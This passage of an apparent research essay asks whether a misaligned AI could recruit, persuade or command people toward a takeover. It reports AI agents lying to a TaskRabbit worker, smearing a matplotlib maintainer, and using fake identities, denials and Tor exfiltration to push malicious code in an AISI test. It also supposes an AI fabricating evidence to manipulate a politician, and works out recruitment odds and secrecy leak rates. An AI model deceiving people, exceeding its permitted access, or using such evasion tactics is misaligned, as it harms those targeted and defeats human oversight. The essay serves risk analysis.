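Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by about four points. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made around 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the shift. The true claims weren't noticeably more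 persuasive than the false ones.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say, and there is no sign yet of phrases that people can't resist. At human speed, it was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. This is weak evidence that the best humans are near a limit on what a short message can do, because the models were mostly general-purpose and not trained specifically to persuade. Beating individual experts is also far short of Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation, which means outdoing the rest of civilisation combined.

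In September 2026 the researchers ran a follow-up they hadn't registered in advance. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

This decay makes the chatbot results easier to reconcile with the failure of election campaigns. A paid volunteer who has just read 37 claims in favour of a policy, and no opposing arguments, will probably rate it higher, whereas voters have months to hear replies and forget what they heard. The conversations in the policy experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long in one without being paid.

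### From a survey answer to a dangerous act

Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a question about public policy hasn't agreed to do anything. Nobody will punish them for the answer, and they can change it tomorrow. An AI's human ally would have to stay loyal despite doubts, arguments from friends and perhaps a visit from the police.

The fourth of the 2026 experiments measured an action, donating to charity. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Beforehand, some talked to an AI and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This shows that an AI can persuade people to give a little money to a cause most of them probably approved of. When the researchers gave people another £1 about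 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got people to act. Conversations full of information led to less political action than their effect on opinions would suggest. This matters for takeover because a soldier who refuses to join a coup usually already has the facts about it. Obedience experiments, in which people believe they are hurting someone, come closer to the kind of act a takeover might require.

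An average shift of 9 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. All of these results also come from short conversations between strangers, so they can't show what happens when someone has talked to the same AI every day for a year.

### The adviser who is usually right

A 2026 forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that a misaligned AI could be persuasive without brilliant arguments if people already had good reasons to trust it. In its hypothetical example, AIs do every remote job better than people, and one of them works for a busy politician. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician has usually listened to the AI since.

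The AI now tries to convince the politician that a loyal adviser is a traitor, making the accusation in its usual helpful tone. The chief of staff happens to mention that the adviser has hardly been in the office. A think tank publishes charts showing that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently bad, and angry emails arrive about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. The AI has invented the charts and some of the emails, and made sure the politician sees the real ones. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest one it can find.

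Mercier's defences work poorly here. The politician judges the source by its competence, and the AI is competent. The politician also checks the claim against other information, but most of that information comes through the AI. Alexander's habit of distrusting strange arguments doesn't help much either, because the claim that an adviser is disloyal is not very strange. The post limits its claim to ideas of this kind and says an AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

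An AI in this position would have to lie rarely. Suppose the politician independently checks one in twenty of the AI's surprising claims and would recognise any lie that got checked. A single lie would have a 95% chance of going undetected, but the chance of twenty lies all going undetected is only about 36% (0.95²⁰). The politician might keep trusting the AI after catching one lie, because even an honest AI makes mistakes and the lie might look like one. The AI can also mislead without lying, by choosing which true things to mention.

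A second AI could expose the first. The post lists this as one of its few reasons for hope but doubts that it would work reliably. The second AI might share the first one's goals or never see the evidence. If the two argued openly, the politician might stop trusting both or pick a favourite. The post also expects politicians who distrust their AIs to lose out to rivals who move faster by trusting theirs. It recommends having AIs with conflicting goals check each other, and not letting copies of one AI share a large memory across a government.

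One commenter replied that politicians already depend on human technical advisers with their own agendas, who may exaggerate threats from their field or favor one party. These advisers have considerable influence but haven't destroyed democracy, and he expected much the same from AIs unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to the AIs about everything. He also asked what catastrophic decision an AI could talk people into that human advisers couldn't. The post's author had no particular decision in mind, but suggested that many smaller ones might add up to a catastrophe.

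The author's better answer is that a human adviser sees one politician at a time and leaves the politician to do most of the thinking, whereas an AI could advise the whole government, summarise everyone's documents and decide what each official sees. The commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs that capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem. I think he is right about the name, because this AI, like Sotala's corporate AI whose advice no employee dares to ignore, would get its power from people who had stopped checking its work.

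Another comment on the post describes a small real example from Britain. Police banned Israeli fans from a football match, and the evidence they cited included an earlier team visit that an AI had made up. The error came to light and the local police chief resigned, which supports the comparison with human advisers. But officials had already made their decision, and the AI wasn't trying to deceive anyone or hide the mistake.

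### Asking a very large number of people

An AI that can't persuade most people could look for the few who are easy to persuade. If it talks to 1.2 billion users and one in 100,000 would help if asked, it could recruit 12,000 people. The rate is invented, but the example shows how an AI could find many helpers even if it failed to persuade the average person.

At the same rate, 99,999 other people hear the proposal for every recruit. If only one in a million of those who refused reported it, there would be about 1,200 reports. The developer could also read the conversations.

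The AI would therefore have to choose whom to ask. Tailoring the message made little difference in the 2025 experiments, but there is some evidence that choosing the right people can work. Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find which kinds of voters responded. In one state, concentrating on those voters brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. A chatbot that people confide in would know far more about them than a canvasser does.

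Even a good filter may not be enough. Suppose one in ten of the people the AI approaches agrees, which is 10,000 times the original rate, and one in 100 of those who refuse reports the approach. To get ten recruits, the AI would have to approach about 100 people, and the chance that at least one of the 90 who refused would report it is about 60% (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). The AI could reduce the risk by starting with a harmless request and asking for more only from people who agreed, but many of them would drop out before the request that mattered.

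Willing people also have to be useful. If one user in 100,000 has access to something the AI needs, and these users are no more willing to help than anyone else, the 12,000 recruits would include an average of 0.12 people with that access, so the AI would probably find none. If the task needed only an ordinary person with a car, nearly all 12,000 might be suitable.

### Voters, officials and accomplices

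To change mass opinion, an AI would need to have a small effect on each of many people. In an election split 51 to 49, the result changes if slightly more than one voter in 100 switches sides. An AI would probably have more influence on a referendum on regulating AI than on a presidential race, since campaigns have more effect when voters have no party label to follow. But millions of people would have to talk to it, either repeatedly or shortly before the vote. Its opponents could use AIs too, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the AIs could decide which positions the AIs will argue for. A campaign this large would also be hard to hide, though an AI that only wanted people to keep using it might not need to conceal much.

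Influencing a few officials takes very few conversations but much more trust from each official. Officials are harder to persuade in one respect, because they often know their subject. In the first two of the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Even the smaller lead is clear, and knowledge protects officials less if they get most of it from the AI. Nobody has run an experiment in which an AI advises officials well for months and then misleads them. For now, the best guide to this risk is how often officials check what their AIs tell them and whether they have another source to check it against.

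Recruiting someone for a dangerous act depends on finding unusual people, so the average effect of a conversation matters very little. The AI might not rely mainly on persuasion, since it could pay recruits or lie to them about the purpose of the job. It would need only a few recruits, but each would need the right access, agree to something they might go to prison for, and remain willing after having time to reconsider. A persuasive AI might get half a country to support a new energy policy and still find nobody at a particular laboratory who would steal for it.

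## Do people follow instructions from machines?

People can follow an instruction without being persuaded of anything. They may comply out of habit or politeness, or because they think somebody else is responsible. In one experiment, people told a small robot that they wanted to stop working, argued with it, and suspected that it was broken, but they kept working even though it hadn't persuaded them.

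Obedience to machines could matter more for takeover than persuasion does, because a takeover plan needs people to do certain things, and most of those people don't have to agree with its purpose.

### Milgram's experiment

The best-known evidence that people obey against their own judgement comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In his 1963 study, 40 men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of learning. Each man played a teacher, and an actor strapped into a chair in the next room played a learner. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher was told to press the next of 30 switches, which seemed to deliver shocks from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 men, 26 continued to 450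 volts.

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 43.6% of 740 people obeyed. The first row below is the usual baseline, in which the teacher could hear the learner scream.

| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner next door | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
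| Somebody else presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Teacher chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

An AI that gives instructions by message is more like the absent experimenter. Dolinski (2024), with 40 people in each of four conditions, also found more obedience when the experimenter was in the room. But an AI could benefit from the effect in the second row, because many of its helpers would do something small and leave the harmful step to another person or a machine.

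Milgram later attributed his results to an "agentic state", in which people stop feeling responsible and act as the instrument of an authority. Many psychologists now doubt this. The main rival account is that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the research was worthwhile. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged five versions of the experiment with 14 professional actors, who stayed in character but didn't know what would happen. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. Nearly all of them refused to go on after the experimenter's fourth prompt, the one most like an order.

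Fourteen actors are a small and unusual sample, but if this account is right, an AI couldn't get people to do much just by sounding commanding. It would have to persuade them that they were helping with something good.

It is also unclear how many of Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. His notes suggest that people found some versions hard to take seriously, and *Meta-Milgram* adds that the experimenter often went beyond the four prompts. So the baseline figure may overstate how many people would knowingly give a stranger severe shocks after hearing only those prompts.

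### Robots in charge

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues adapted Milgram's procedure to a merely boring task. They asked 27 people to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes and told them they could leave whenever they liked. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter prompted them to continue. For 14 people the experimenter was an actor in a lab coat, and for the other 13 it was a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Two of the researchers report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86% obeyed the human to the end and 46% obeyed the robot, which works out to 12 people and 6 people.

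IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* explains that a researcher in the next room secretly controlled the robot, while participants were told they were helping the engineering department test an advanced AI. The researchers noted that some participants may have attributed the robot's authority to a person, in which case they were obeying the university rather than the robot.

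A follow-up, *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), varied the robot's body and how autonomous it seemed. Neither made a detectable difference, and about half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. A Polish experiment by Maj and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap between human and machine. Their university, SWPS, reports that 63% obeyed a humanoid robot on the file-renaming task and 75% obeyed a person. But people renamed an average of 224 files for the robot and 355 for the human, so people who obey a machine may still not do much useful work for it.

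Some of the same researchers had already tried a robot in Milgram's own experiment. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports that 90% of participants pressed every switch, whether a robot or a person gave the instructions. According to Science in Poland, two people in each group withdrew, which implies groups of about 20. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. Because of ethical limits on this kind of research, it also stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, which is when the learner in Milgram's experiments first demanded to be let out.

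People have also followed a robot's directions in a simulated emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, although people could have left through the door they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot's directions, including those who had just seen it get lost.

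The researchers thought that people might have guessed they were in no real danger, or followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it. Many were students, who may trust technology more than most people do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that they could stop people following only by having the robot make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Frightened people in an unfamiliar building have little time to think and good reason to assume that an emergency robot knows the way out. An AI could exploit this, but only while the emergency lasted.

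### Advice and rules from language models

These robots spoke from scripts or had a person controlling them, so their results are mainly of historical interest. A language model can write its own instructions and answer objections.

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether advice written by an early language model, GPT-J, could make people lie for money. The researchers asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Higher numbers earned more, up to £3 for a six, although only one person in ten was paid. Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5. People who read no advice averaged 3.98, so some of them were already lying. Those who read AI advice to lie averaged 4.59, and 32% of them claimed a six, compared with 21% of those who read no advice.

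Human-written advice to lie (4.58) had almost the same effect as the AI's, and so did AI advice that people knew came from an AI (4.61). AI advice to be honest made no difference, so advice worked only when it recommended the choice that paid more. People who had read advice to lie also thought lying was easier to justify, so the advice probably served more as an excuse than as an instruction. The average claim rose by only about 30 pence.

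A direct request to cheat may work less well. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), people received written instructions from another person about how honestly to report die rolls. Many who were told to cheat as much as possible reported honestly, even though complying would have earned them money. AI systems given the same instructions usually cheated. A misaligned AI might therefore find it easier to get other AIs than people to do some dishonest tasks.

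The closest recent experiment on AI authority tested whether people would follow a rule against their own interest. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins, worth 10 cents each, that disappeared one per second. People could press a button at any time and keep what was left, but the rule was to wait until a sign changed, which happened after 12 seconds. Waiting cost them $1.20. Nobody benefited from the rule, and there was no punishment for breaking it. Even so, 64.3% obeyed when they heard that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 63.9% when they heard that another participant had.

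For years, experiments with rules made by people have found similar compliance rates, typically 50% to 65%. So the result probably reflects people's respect for rules more than any special authority of ChatGPT. It also suggests that attributing a rule to an AI doesn't make people less willing to follow it, at least when following it harms nobody.

Whether an instruction came from a person or an AI did matter when following it would hurt someone else. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people. In the first, participants imagined working in human resources and recommending a salary cut for a single parent. Their supervisor, either a person or an AI program, told them to make an unusually large cut because single parents take more days off. People followed the human supervisor more closely than the AI. This is hard to reconcile with the Polish shock experiment, where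 people obeyed the robot as much as the human, though imagining a salary cut is very different from pressing a switch. Across all these studies, a human's advantage over a machine ranges from nothing to 40 percentage points.

### Software as a boss

Millions of people already take instructions from software at work. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of Uber and Lyft drivers, calls this algorithmic management. The app offers a driver a trip and allows a few seconds to accept it. The company's software sets the fare, suggests the route, and records how often the driver declines trips and how passengers rate them. The UK Supreme Court cited this control in 2021 when it ruled that Uber's drivers were workers with employment rights. Uber could temporarily lock drivers out of the app for declining too many trips and permanently remove them for low ratings.

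In warehouses, software tells workers which item to fetch and measures how long they take. The Verge reported in 2019 that Amazon had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for working too slowly. In a letter the site obtained, a lawyer for the company said that its system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

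Delivery software can push people into breaking the law. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described how delivery platforms kept shortening the time allowed for each order. The limit for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders jumped red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid fines for lateness, and the system then set shorter limits based partly on their faster times. After the article appeared, one platform added a button that let customers offer to wait a few more minutes.

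Workers also learn to work around the software. In 2019 drivers at an airport near Washington switched off their apps together every evening, so that Uber and Lyft would detect a shortage and raise fares. In 2020 Bloomberg found that Amazon delivery drivers in Chicago were hanging phones in trees near a pick-up point, because the software offered jobs first to the closest phone. These workers knew what the software measured and could talk to each other, and they followed its instructions only when that paid.

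The software's authority comes from the company. Drivers follow its instructions because the company pays them, a contract sets out the terms, and courts enforce the contract. The law can also take away some of that authority. A European Union directive requires a human to make any decision to dismiss a platform worker or close their account. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026.

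A misaligned AI that secretly controlled a dispatch system would inherit this authority, much as Weber's new rulers inherited the officials of the old regime. Thousands of couriers would carry its parcels without knowing anything had changed. But the authority covers only what the job normally involves. A courier who will deliver any sealed box probably won't break into a building because the app says so, and word of such an order would soon reach the company, the police or the other couriers. An AI that hires people on its own account lacks an employer's authority unless it pretends to be acting for an employer.

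### Would people comply when it mattered?

No experiment has come close to testing obedience to a machine at the stakes a takeover might involve. The people in the smoke-filled corridor may have thought they were risking their own lives, but they were trying to escape. The shocks that the Polish participants may have thought they were giving a stranger went no higher than 150 volts. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, another recent Milgram-style study, also had to stop at 150 volts, for ethical reasons. In Milgram's version with a learner who mentioned heart trouble, 33 of 40 people went beyond 150 volts but only 26 reached 450, so a test that stops early will somewhat overstate how many would obey to the end.

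Researchers have only partly tested what happens when people know that no human is in charge. Leib and Suri told people that advice or a rule came from an AI, and it made no difference, but those people also knew that human researchers had set up the study and would pay them. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which a robot ran the session by itself for half of the 32 participants, with no researcher in the room. Those participants trusted the robot's help less than the other half did, whose robot was assisting a human. That suggests machines lose some authority when no person backs them, although these participants still knew they were at a university. No one in any of these experiments was told that an AI was acting only for itself.

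An AI that wanted obedience would have good reason to hide that it is a machine. For a decade or more, callers posing as police officers phoned American fast-food restaurants and told managers to strip-search an employee. By 2004 there had been about 70 such cases. A voice on the phone with no real authority could get ordinary people to do something seriously harmful and illegal. The cases don't show how often such calls work, because nobody knows how many managers hung up.

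None of the machine experiments asked people to break the law. Lying about a die roll isn't a crime, and the delivery riders were given deadlines they could meet only by breaking traffic rules, but weren't told to break them. In the nearest test, the orders came from a human and broke hospital rules rather than the law. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown doctor phone 22 nurses and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose marked on an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules forbade taking such an order by phone, but 21 of the nurses started to carry it out before an observer stopped them.

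The chance to consult others seems to make the biggest difference. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the nurse experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose, though knowing the drug probably helped too. In Milgram's experiments, two colleagues who refused were enough to cut obedience from 62.5% to 10%, and disagreement between two experimenters cut it to 20%. One of the restaurant hoaxes ended when a maintenance worker refused to take part and the assistant manager rang her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line.

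None of the machine experiments allowed this kind of consultation, so nobody has measured how quickly people would stop obeying an AI once one person refused. Soldiers and data-centre engineers usually have colleagues nearby and a superior they can ring. An AI giving them a strange order would therefore have to keep them from asking anyone about it, or control the answer they got.

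## What happened when AI agents hired or pressured people?

Outside the laboratory, AI agents have hired people, invited them to events, attacked one programmer's reputation and tried to trick another into approving harmful code. Most of these people didn't know they were taking part in a test, so their reactions are a useful check on the compliance rates psychologists measure. Only a handful of cases are well documented, and some of the most famous claims about them are exaggerated.

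### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known early case comes from tests of GPT-4 that ARC Evals ran before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. ARC Evals, which later became METR, studied whether language models could operate on their own. Its write-up, *The TaskRabbit example*, reproduces most of what the model wrote.

The testers told the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They gave it a login for TaskRabbit, where people hire others for odd jobs, along with a fake name and a debit card with $250. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the results in text.

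The model offered $20, and a worker opened the account within minutes. Logging in required solving another CAPTCHA. The model proposed delegating the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at it. The researcher replaced this proposal with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot and got the answer.

When a second puzzle appeared, the worker jokingly asked whether "Mary" was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The testers hadn't suggested the lie. The worker sent the second answer, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model got back to it. The researcher ended the test to avoid bothering the worker again.

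*GPT4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, Cox's report for Vice, correctly calls the worker unwitting, but the model's lie achieved very little. The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle before asking the question, so the model gained only one more answer by lying, and it came too late to use. The test showed that a model could invent a plausible excuse when it needed one, but not that it would have looked for a human helper by itself, since the testers had to suggest this twice.

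### A story in the park and a parade that didn't exist

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites a storytelling event organised by AI Village, a project that gave several language-model agents the goal of writing a story and sharing it with 100 people in person. In June 2025, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco, where a human volunteer hosted the event for the agents. The guests knew that AIs had organised it, and that was probably why many of them came. The project's agents later sent open-source programmers unsolicited "acts of kindness", which Willison mentions when discussing the matplotlib case below.

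The supplement's other example, the Halloween parade, is much weaker evidence that AI can bring people together. On 31 October 2024, a crowd gathered in the centre of Dublin for a parade that nobody had arranged, and the police asked people to go home. The crowd had seen the parade advertised on a website that listed Halloween events and earned money from visitors. The site's owner, who lived in Pakistan, told reporters that his staff wrote the listings with some help from AI and had published this one by mistake.

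Search engines then ranked the page highly, and people shared it on social media. So software may have helped write the false listing and certainly helped spread it, but people ran the site and published the page. No AI had the goal of gathering a crowd, and it's misleading to say a language model caused one to gather. The crowd shows that a false notice can get many people to act without anyone persuading them individually, as long as the action is something they already want to do. The notice stopped working once the police contradicted it.

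### Jobs advertised and jobs done

The errand website RentAHuman opened in February 2026. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. Workers join expecting that the client may be an AI, so nobody has to hide that from them.

RentAHuman's hundreds of thousands of profiles are only offers to work. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or 4 cents per user per month. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles in the site's early days, when it claimed more than 70,000 workers.

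Completed jobs seem to be much rarer. Landes mentions a $40 parcel collection that attracted 30 applicants and still hadn't been done. A reporter tried the site for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) and earned nothing. The German newspaper *Die Zeit* interviewed people who had supposedly worked for bots, and a researcher, Christopher Helm, who had found the platform's internal data unprotected and counted the completed jobs. Artificial Studio (2026), a software company that summarises the investigation on its blog, concludes that the hype about AI agents managing human labour on a large scale was untrue.

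It's also hard to tell how many of the clients are AIs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job offers on the site and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. A person may still have thought of some of those 99 jobs and posted them with a script. *Rent a human*, from heise online, notes that people write some of the requests and that some are nonsense, probably meant to create publicity. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026), an agent that does the hiring usually works for a company or a developer.

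Mehta and Deshkumar also found six kinds of abuse among the offers, including credential fraud and impersonation. They studied what clients asked for, so their results don't show how many workers agreed. Still, 30 people applied to collect one parcel, and the site seems to be short mainly of genuine paid work. An AI that offered real money for an innocent-looking errand would probably have no trouble finding someone to do it.

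### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent tried to change someone's decision by damaging his reputation. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs that people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept from outside programmers. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required any submission of new code to involve a human who understood it. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change, and Shambaugh closed the request.

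The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh. It had looked through his past work and searched for personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and got some facts wrong. Shambaugh already knew the author was an AI and didn't give in. The agent later apologised. The maintainers eventually decided that the proposed speed improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

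The attack worked better on bystanders. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually when the commenters had followed a link to its blog without reading his account or the original discussion. Commenters aren't a random sample of readers, and agreeing with a blog post takes little effort, but this is some evidence that an AI can turn strangers against someone who obstructs it.

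The agent's anonymous operator eventually came forward and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and answer comments without asking first. According to the operator, nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, and nobody read the post before it was published. A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down, but also not to be an asshole.

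Outsiders can't verify whether the agent acted without direction. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned that a lot of supposedly autonomous behaviour by such agents had turned out to be the work of humans. Shambaugh found that the agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests that software was doing the writing, though a person could still have given it the idea. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

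Shambaugh could not stop the agent. It stayed online for six days after the attack, while its operator's main correction was to tell it to be more professional. The operator then deleted the machine the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

### Invented colleagues

A more serious case followed in July, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

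In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from 9 of AISI's 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about a fifth of them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Unlike the agents that broke into company systems that summer, it needed a person's approval. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. In Milgram's experiments, participants found it much easier to refuse when colleagues refused. The agent tried to produce the opposite effect by inventing colleagues who approved.

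When another user said publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then replaced the harmful part with a new version and claimed to have corrected an accidental mistake. It also sent messages and files directly to people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

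The refusal protected the project but didn't stop the agent, which considered returning under a new identity. On 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised action, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. Errors in some of the instructions made the challenge seem to have no permitted solution, but they can't fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

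It's also unclear whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In its written reasoning, it called GitHub, the website hosting the project, "genuinely real", but iTnews says the agent apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. If so, it may have thought it was playing a game in which tricking them was allowed. AISI calls the evidence mixed and plans an independent review by METR. Scientific American couldn't get an interview with AISI, so for now the public account depends heavily on AISI's own reading of its records.

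Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists saw the case as a warning against relying on one person's approval. If each reviewer would wrongly accept malicious code 5% of the time, requiring approval from two reviewers who decide independently would reduce the risk to 0.25%. Fake supporters could undo much of this benefit by misleading both reviewers in the same way.

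The agents had more success with each other. One left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. The closest thing to a network of helpers in any of these cases was therefore a group of AIs.

### Why this wasn't recruitment for a takeover

None of these agents is known to have asked anyone to help an AI gain power, and none gained a witting ally. People had given them limited tasks, such as opening an account or solving a hacking challenge. The AISI agent needed the maintainer's approval to finish its task and would have had no obvious use for them afterwards. An AI trying to take over would have to keep or replace its helpers for as long as it depended on people.

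The matplotlib and AISI cases weaken one reason for thinking that AIs won't manipulate people, because they show that an agent can lie to someone in its way without having an ambitious goal or being told to deceive. A misaligned AI that wanted power would have at least as much reason to lie. The agents could find the right person, research them and write to them fluently, but both maintainers refused.

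Those refusals may not predict what other people would do. Maintainers are used to rejecting code from strangers, can test what they receive, and usually discuss it in public, where others can point out a trick. An accountant who gets a private message that seems to come from a manager has fewer of these advantages.

We are also more likely to hear about attempts that somebody noticed. AISI avoided much of this bias within its own test by searching all of the more than 212,000 messages in its 122 runs. Most operators check far less carefully. If Shambaugh had accepted the code, there would have been no attack and no story, and the operator might never have looked at how the agent dealt with people.

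## How large can a secret network of helpers grow?

Shambaugh could write about the AI agent that attacked him because he had never agreed to help it. An AI that relied on people to help it take over in secret would need them to keep quiet, perhaps for years. More helpers could do more of the work, but any of them might reveal the secret.

### A simple leak model

Suppose a network has N members, and each has the same probability p of exposing it in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that one member stays silent for a year is 1 − p. The chance that all of them stay silent for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), so the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

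If p is 1%, an invented figure, the chance of exposure within a year is about 5% for 5 members, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. Time matters as much as size, so five members who must keep quiet for ten years run the same 39% risk as 50 members who must do so for one. If an AI needed 50 helpers for only a month, the risk would be about 4%.

The answer depends heavily on p. For 50 members over one year, the chance of exposure is about 5% if p is 0.1% and 92% if p is 5%. So the model is of little use without evidence about how often real people give secrets away.

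### Estimating the leak rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p, the chance that any one member leaks in a given year, from three secrets that came out. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His formula for the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)). In it, 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of N members leaks in a given year, and Grimes uses it as the yearly rate of exposure.

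This gives almost the same answer as the simple model for small groups but a lower risk for large ones, because the rate can never exceed one exposure a year. With 500 members and a p of 1%, the chance of exposure within a year is 63% instead of 99%.

Grimes assumed that each of his three secrets had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He also counted everyone who could have known, which makes p as low as the evidence allows. For each rate, the last column below gives the number of people who, by his formula, could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure.

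| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people a year | Five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 2,521 people |
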